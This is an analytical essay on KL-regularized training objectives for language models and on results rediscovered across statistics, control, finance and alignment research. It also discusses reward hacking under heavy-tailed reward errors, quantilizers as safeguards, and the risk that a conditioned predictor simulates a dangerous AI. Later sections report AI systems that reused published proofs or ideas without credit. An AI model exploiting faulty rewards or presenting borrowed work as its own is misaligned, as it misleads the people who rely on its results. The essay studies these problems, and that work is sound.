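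The idea resembles a rule from economics that judges a choice by its worst expected result over a set of possible beliefs. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989, but Cohen and colleagues do not mention it in their survey of related work. They took the remedy from earlier research on imitation by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, and they credit the tools of their theorem to algorithmic information theory, which dates from the 1960s. These ideas were not new, but there is no sign that anyone had combined them into a result about reward-seeking policies, so this case does not meet the first condition for a cost.

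### Limiting the ratio instead of its logarithm

Between 2020 and 2021, researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, developed a more direct answer to unreliable rewards. In their theory of pessimism, a learner trusts an estimated reward less where the data are sparse. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applied this theory to DPO.

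They measure coverage by C, the average of π(y)/π0(y) over the policy's own outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under the policy is at most √C times its root-mean-square error under the reference. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so large ratios affect it much less. In the first heavy-tailed row of the table, the policy's KL divergence is about 1 but C is about 10,000, so the average error under the policy could be about 100 times the root-mean-square error under the reference. The chi-squared divergence, defined as (C − 1)/2, measures coverage directly. It also blocks the heavy-tail construction when the reward has a finite variance, because the gain cannot exceed √((C − 1) × variance). In that example, a gain of 15 requires C to be at least 301.

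The new algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0) and limiting extreme values. Suppose the reference model gives an answer one time in a million, and a faulty reward model scores that answer 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.05, the tilted distribution gives this answer 99.8% of the time, while the χPO optimum gives it 0.002% of the time. χPO would suppress a correct proof just as strongly if it were equally rare, which is one reason not to use this penalty when a program can check answers.

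Huang and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it is compared against, whereas DPO needs global coverage. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the optimum, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues cite the offline learning papers throughout. Among the safeguards, this is the strongest case that the separation held back alignment research, because the theory existed before DPO, DPO needed it, and the change to the algorithm was small. The delay was about fourteen months, from DPO's release in May 2023 to χPO's in July 2024.

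Alignment researchers had proposed a stricter limit years earlier. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, introduced *quantilizers* as an alternative to maximizing expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a reference distribution by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the reference. The expected harm from anything the designers forgot to include is therefore at most 1/q times what the reference would cause. According to *When to Use Quantilization* (Carey, 2019), this is appealing because a teacher writing a reward may forget some possible failures, but probably not the mistakes that the teacher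 often makes.

Choosing from the top 1% gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.605, and the average and largest probability ratios are both 100. The table shows how much another policy within each of these limits could raise the probability of a disastrous action that the reference policy takes one time in a billion.

| What the limit applies to | Limit | Highest probability of the action |
|---|---|---|
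| Average log ratio (KL) | 4.605 | 24.9% |
| Average ratio (chi-squared) | 100 | 0.03% |
| Largest ratio (quantilizer) | 100 | 0.00001% |

The quantilizer's advantage shrinks over many decisions. If it makes two choices from the top 1%, a pair of actions can become 10,000 times as probable as under the base distribution. The quantilizer also doesn't guarantee any improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average of V eventually returns to its original level as selection favors ever higher rewards.

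Risk analysts know the same calculation as expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. Breuer and Csiszár describe it in a footnote as the highest expected loss over all distributions whose ratio to the original is at most 1/α, citing a 2004 textbook by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied. With α = q and losses in place of utility, the worst-case distribution is a quantilizer. It is unclear from the resemblance whether Taylor knew of expected shortfall. The older theory might not have helped anyway, since the main difficulties were choosing a safe reference and sampling from its best actions.

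GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the idea as mostly a theoretical tool, but that has partly changed. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model toward the reference model restricted to correct answers. That target is a quantilizer whose q is the reference model's pass rate.

### From control to predictive models

The Bayesian reading of RLHF reached alignment research quickly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley published it in May 2022, and by January 2023 it had become a step in a larger safety argument. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using language models as predictors of the world. For example, one could condition a model on a researcher starting a project and read its prediction of the results a year later. Prompting is the simplest way to condition the model, and Hubinger and colleagues list reinforcement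 learning with a KL penalty as another, citing Korbak and Perez.

If training conditions a predictor on high reward, as in the Bayesian reading, designers need to ask what kind of world would produce a high-reward text. A brilliant paper on AI safety might come from a human expert, or from a dangerous AI that the model predicts will exist by the time the paper is written. Hubinger and colleagues treat the second possibility as one of the main risks of their approach. They also note that one can condition only on what a model could observe. Camera footage of a diamond in a vault is evidence that the diamond is there, but also that someone has put a picture of one in front of the camera.

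Control theorists had met a simpler form of this problem. In the raft example, conditioning on success made the current look favorable. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately use such inferences about hidden causes, but they warn that it is hard to predict what a model will infer. They are also unsure whether a model trained with RLHF is still best described as a predictor. One reason for caution is that training may not reach the exact solution in practice. The two papers appeared only eight months apart, so the separation could have done little harm, although the mathematics had been available in Levine's tutorial since 2018.

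### What separate work gave

Separate starting points also led researchers to ideas they might have missed if they had shared a single literature. GDC's inventors began with constraints on a whole collection of texts, which someone who begins with a reward for each text would rarely consider.

Knowing less of the older theory can also lead to a simpler algorithm. DPO is easier to train than Inverse Preference Learning, which kept more of the methods of sequential control.

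Independent work also provides a check. Kruse and colleagues recommended polynomial divergences because of the tails of financial losses, and Huang and colleagues chose the chi-squared divergence because of gaps in preference data. Two groups with different problems found KL too permissive, which suggests that the weakness lies in the divergence rather than in either field's assumptions. Independent work is less useful for checking the theorems, since a second proof adds little to a correct one.

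Reading widely takes time, and much of that time would be wasted. Writing out a five-line proof is faster than finding the original. Longer results are worth finding, but they are hard to search for. In 2019, someone who wanted to know what a KL penalty guarantees would have had to search for "model risk" and "uncertainty sets" in papers about insurance and portfolios. Connecting fields can also introduce errors. The mistaken flow-network comparison, for example, was an attempt to test a method against one from another literature.

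## Ways to connect the literatures

The flow-network comparison went wrong because "reward" meant r in one field and exp(r) in another. An author or reviewer can catch this kind of mistake by answering six questions about a new objective before comparing it with an old one.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What is the reference distribution? | A reference that follows the policy loses its influence over time |
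| What is the reward? | One field's reward can be the exponential of another's |
| What is β? | Some papers write β for what others call 1/β |
| Which way does the KL run? | GRPO's penalty has the reverse gradient of RLHF's, and a different optimum |
| Does the reward apply to tokens or to whole texts? | Tilting each token gives a different distribution from tilting the text |
| Where do the samples come from? | Data that leave out some outputs cannot determine their probabilities |

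The next step is to solve the objective for a small example and compare log [π(y)/π0(y)] with the reward. For the tilted distribution,

log [ π(y)/π0(y) ] = r(y)/β − log Z,

which is a straight line with slope 1/β. The example needs at least three different rewards, because a line passes through any two points.

### The check applied to best-of-two sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, and researchers often compare it with RLHF at the same KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw earns at most r(y), and F⁻(y) the probability that it earns less. The best of n draws earns at most r(y) only if all of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two outputs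 have the same reward, the probability of ending up with y is therefore

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For the three replies from the first section, F is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With two draws, F² is 0.25, 0.64 and 1, so the replies have probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. Dividing these by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 1.3 and 1.8, whose logarithms are −0.69, 0.26 and 0.59. The reward rises by 1 from each reply to the next, but the log-ratio rises by 0.96 and then by only 0.33. A tilted distribution would need β = 1.05 to match the first rise and β = 3.07 to match the second, so best-of-two sampling does not produce the tilted distribution of this reward at any β.

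| Method | Brush-off | Vague | Exact | First rise | Second rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of two | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Soft best of two, β = 1 | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GRPO's penalty, β = 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 | 0.55 | 1.34 |

The soft version in the third row picks one of its n draws at random, with weights exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. With two draws, its distribution also fails to match the tilted one, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that it approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, with a KL error that shrinks like 1/n.

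A method can fail the check and still work well. Best-of-two sampling, for example, has an expected reward of 1.110 and a divergence of 0.141 from the reference. The tilted distribution with the same divergence has an expected reward of 1.128, which is only slightly higher.

The same small example shows that a published formula for that divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is not exact. The formula gives 0.193 for two draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound and list six papers that give it as the divergence itself. If a model has two equally likely replies, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

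The result of the check depends on which reward the author names. If the three rewards were 0, 0.96 and 1.28, best-of-two sampling would give the tilted distribution at β = 1. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling as a tilt by rank. For a continuous reward, it multiplies the reference by F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, so only the order of the rewards matters. If the exact answer had a reward of 200 instead of 2, best-of-two sampling would still choose it 36% of the time. Almost any distribution is a tilted one under some reward, so calling a method "equivalent to KL-regularized reinforcement learning" means little unless the reward is the one its users care about.

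*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, when the reward is continuous, the two distributions match if and only if the reward has a maximum and an output's shortfall from that maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. (The paper's β is 1/β here.) The paper also covers long texts in which each step depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum over steps. As the text grows, the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the text's length, approaches zero, but n must grow exponentially with the length. At a divergence of 0.1 per token, a text of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 samples.

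One method for computing the tilted distribution shows why it helps to write a problem in a common form. It works backward to compute a value h for each state by summing, over the possible next states, the next state's h times its reference probability times the exponential of the reward for moving there. This is Todorov's linear Bellman equation from 2006, with rewards on moves instead of costs on states.

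The check tests only the ideal solution, so it cannot reveal a run that stops early or a program that computes the wrong gradient. One counterexample can refute an equivalence, but passing on three outputs doesn't prove it. The check also has to treat each prompt separately, because a tilt over a pool of answers to many prompts also shifts probability between prompts, as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* points out.

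### Tutorials and unifying papers

A tutorial can explain a connection once for everyone. Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference is the natural test of whether this leads researchers to cite across fields, and the evidence from the ten papers in the citation section is mixed. Both papers from 2017 cite the control literature directly. After the tutorial, Ziegler and colleagues cited neither the tutorial nor the control papers, Korbak and colleagues cited both, and Rafailov and colleagues cited only the tutorial.

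A handful of papers cannot show what would have happened without the tutorial. A better test would measure the share of papers with a KL penalty that cite either the control papers or the tutorial each year. It would then compare that trend with the same trend for a connection that had no popular tutorial, such as the one to financial model risk. The share is more informative than the number of citations because the number of papers on RLHF has grown so much.

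*Agentic Monte Carlo*, from June 2026, is a good example of attribution. Hwang and colleagues credit Levine and Korbak when they introduce the link between reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference. They credit Korbak again beside the formula and put their own proof in an appendix, noting that they include it for completeness. Their related-work section goes back to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and to Toussaint and Storkey in 2006. Readers can therefore tell that the new part is the use of the posterior to steer agents whose weights and token probabilities are hidden. Deleu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in one sentence, introducing their proof of the tilted solution with the remark that it "can be found in various contexts in the literature".

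Unifying accounts can also spread errors. *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (2026), a blog post, presents RLHF, DPO and GRPO as versions of one objective, but the usual implementation of GRPO has a different optimum from the other two, as the last row of the table shows. The post's reading list has four papers, none by Levine, Korbak, Todorov or Kappen. A unification is more useful when it states where the equivalence fails, as Bhole and colleagues' does for random dynamics.

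Textbooks can connect the fields for people who haven't yet specialized, but readers may skip the chapters that do so. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers topics from dynamic programming to RLHF and reasoning models. Its suggested route for readers interested in language models leaves out the part on offline reinforcement learning, even though Huang and colleagues applied that field's theory of pessimism to DPO.

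### Searching for the same thing under another name

Tutorials help only with connections that somebody has already noticed. To find a new one, a researcher has to search using another field's terms, and there are many terms for KL-regularized objectives.

| Field | Name for the tilted distribution | Name for β log Z |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Exponential tilting, Esscher transform | Scaled cumulant generating function |
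| Physics | Canonical or Gibbs distribution | Minus the free energy |
| Optimal control | Optimal controlled dynamics | Minus the cost-to-go |
| Reinforcement learning | Boltzmann policy | Soft value |
| Financial risk | Worst-case distribution | Entropic risk measure |

Jargon seems to reduce a paper's audience even within its own field. In 2021 Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola examined 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that draws biologists, geologists and archaeologists. Papers with more jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations. This is a correlation, and papers on narrow topics may both need more jargon and interest fewer people.

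In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson named the general problem "undiscovered public knowledge". He had noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers. No one had connected the two findings until Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients tolerate cold. Researchers using this method, now called literature-based discovery, look for two terms, A and C, that no paper discusses together but that each appear with an intermediate term, B, in separate literatures.

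Searching for shared terms could have connected the safety results in the previous section. Papers on reward hacking and papers on financial model risk both discuss KL divergence and heavy tails, so a search for those two terms outside machine learning might have led Kwa and colleagues to the work of Kruse and colleagues. But KL divergence has several names, and finance papers often call it "relative entropy", which a search for "KL" would miss. These terms also appear in so many papers that someone would still have to pick out the useful connections.

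Semantic search tries to solve the naming problem by comparing meanings. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the closest matches to a query. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen et al., 2026) applied this to 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries. A language model first described each one in plain English, because semantic search handles formulas poorly. With a small search model, these descriptions raised the share of queries with the right theorem in the top 20 results from 9.0% to 25.2%.

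They tested the system on 111 queries that mathematicians wrote from memory about theorems they knew:

| System | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem search | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 19.8% | Not reported |
| Google | Not possible | 37.8% |

The system still missed more than half the theorems, and the test was easier than searching across fields because the people who wrote the queries knew the result existed and its usual vocabulary. Most of the queries came from algebraic geometry, analysis and differential equations. The success rate could be much lower for a control engineer looking for a result in insurance mathematics.

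The index also covers only formal statements, 99.5% of them from arXiv, a preprint server that opened in 1991. Ziegler and colleagues gave the optimal policy as a formula in running text, so an index of theorems would not contain it. Donsker and Varadhan's original 1975 paper is outside the index, though later papers may restate their theorem. One stated purpose of *Matlas*, a similar search engine by Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), is to find a result's historical origins.

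Better search would also save work in mathematics generally. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5% of which were withdrawn because their results had already appeared elsewhere. That is about 350 papers, counting only those whose authors found out and withdrew them.

### Forgotten results and false novelty

Language models can search through far more papers than a person can, and they have already found many forgotten results. The best-documented cases concern problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom's online list of these problems had 1,105 entries at the end of October 2025, 685 of them marked "open". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved, and significant partial progress on ten others.

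Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, ran a larger search of 700 problems listed as open, and human experts evaluated its findings. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 13 problems as addressed, but only five of the solutions seemed new and the other eight were already in the literature. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the team explained that many of the problems had stayed "open" because the relevant papers were obscure, not because the problems were hard.

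AI systems also prove results that were already known. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026, but the literature already contained solutions to some of them. Problem 397, for instance, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

*From Solvers to Research* gives counts from a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, up to June 2026. The register lists 57 problems where an AI system worked with little human involvement and nobody has identified comparable earlier work, and another 24 where somebody found such work afterward. These counts do not give an error rate, because the register is selective, its categories overlap, and it includes partial and incorrect solutions. They do show that people often check for novelty after the proof.

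That check can never be complete. After an AI system solved Erdős problem 728, a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched the literature and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that an earlier solution may still exist.

Tests with expert referees give a better idea of how often AI systems fail to credit their sources. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that referees found missing or incorrect citations in 23 of 39 solutions in the project's second round. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had published for a similar problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, though they reused even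 the labels in its proof.

Another case more closely resembles the history of KL-regularized objectives. One system reduced a probability problem to a condition on colorings. After a simple rescaling, this condition is an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians had studied for years. The system missed this connection. Abouzaid and colleagues note that it could otherwise have used a published theorem to settle part of the problem it left open. An AI system can therefore miss an equivalence between two notations just as people do, even when the algebra is simple.

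Citation has since improved. First Proof (2026) reported that in its third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered seven of ten problems correctly, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra and other models many times and checks their work, answered nine problems correctly and cited adequately in seven. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

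The problem extends beyond mathematical proofs. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% were paraphrases of existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledgment. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at finding ideas that a model had deliberately copied. Reviewers of ordinary papers may search less thoroughly than these experts, who were told to look for similarities.

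For a researcher with a new objective, AI search is therefore more useful for finding possible precedents than for confirming novelty. The researcher can read and check any paper the system finds, but an empty result is much weaker evidence. The search should be more likely to find earlier work if the researcher supplies the formula, a plain description and the other fields' names from the table above, rather than only the new method's name.

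### Reviewing and credit

Reviewers are well placed to ask for connections, but conference rules deal mainly with recent work. ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, told reviewers to treat papers from roughly the previous four months as contemporaneous, so authors did not have to compare their work with them. This is fair to groups that make the same discovery at about the same time, like those behind DPO and Inverse Preference Learning. It does not help when a loss first appeared seven years earlier under another name, as the Relative Trajectory Balance loss did in Trust-PCL. Authors should cite the older paper, but that happens only if an author or reviewer knows it exists.

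Authors could be asked to answer the six questions in half a page that reviewers from different fields could all read. A reviewer who had never heard of flow networks could then recognize the tilted distribution. Reviewers could also grade attribution separately, as in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), where about 30 referees gave each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. A single overall score can hide the fact that a correct proof cites no sources, or lead to the rejection of a useful paper for a fault that one added citation would fix.

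Automating the novelty check is harder. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that translates a paper's statements into Lean and then judges whether they are new. The paper argues against judging novelty only by whether a statement appears in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A statement may be missing because it is trivial and nobody thought it worth adding, or because it is well known but not yet formalized. The result giving the optimal policy for a KL-regularized objective could be missing for both reasons, since its proof is short and most of its history is in ordinary papers.

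Stricter checks for precedents can backfire if reviewers treat every precedent as a reason to reject. Authors then have a reason not to look for earlier versions of their result, or not to mention the ones they find. Some journals have weakened this incentive. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm or extend a finding another group published up to six months earlier. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and does not require a new method.

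Papers that prove an equivalence or correct a shared formula may offer no new algorithm or better benchmark score, but leading venues can still accept them. For example, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Beirami and colleagues' paper, whose main result is that a commonly used formula is wrong. One acceptance doesn't show how many similar papers reviewers rejected. Conferences could label such submissions and publish their acceptance rate next to the overall rate.
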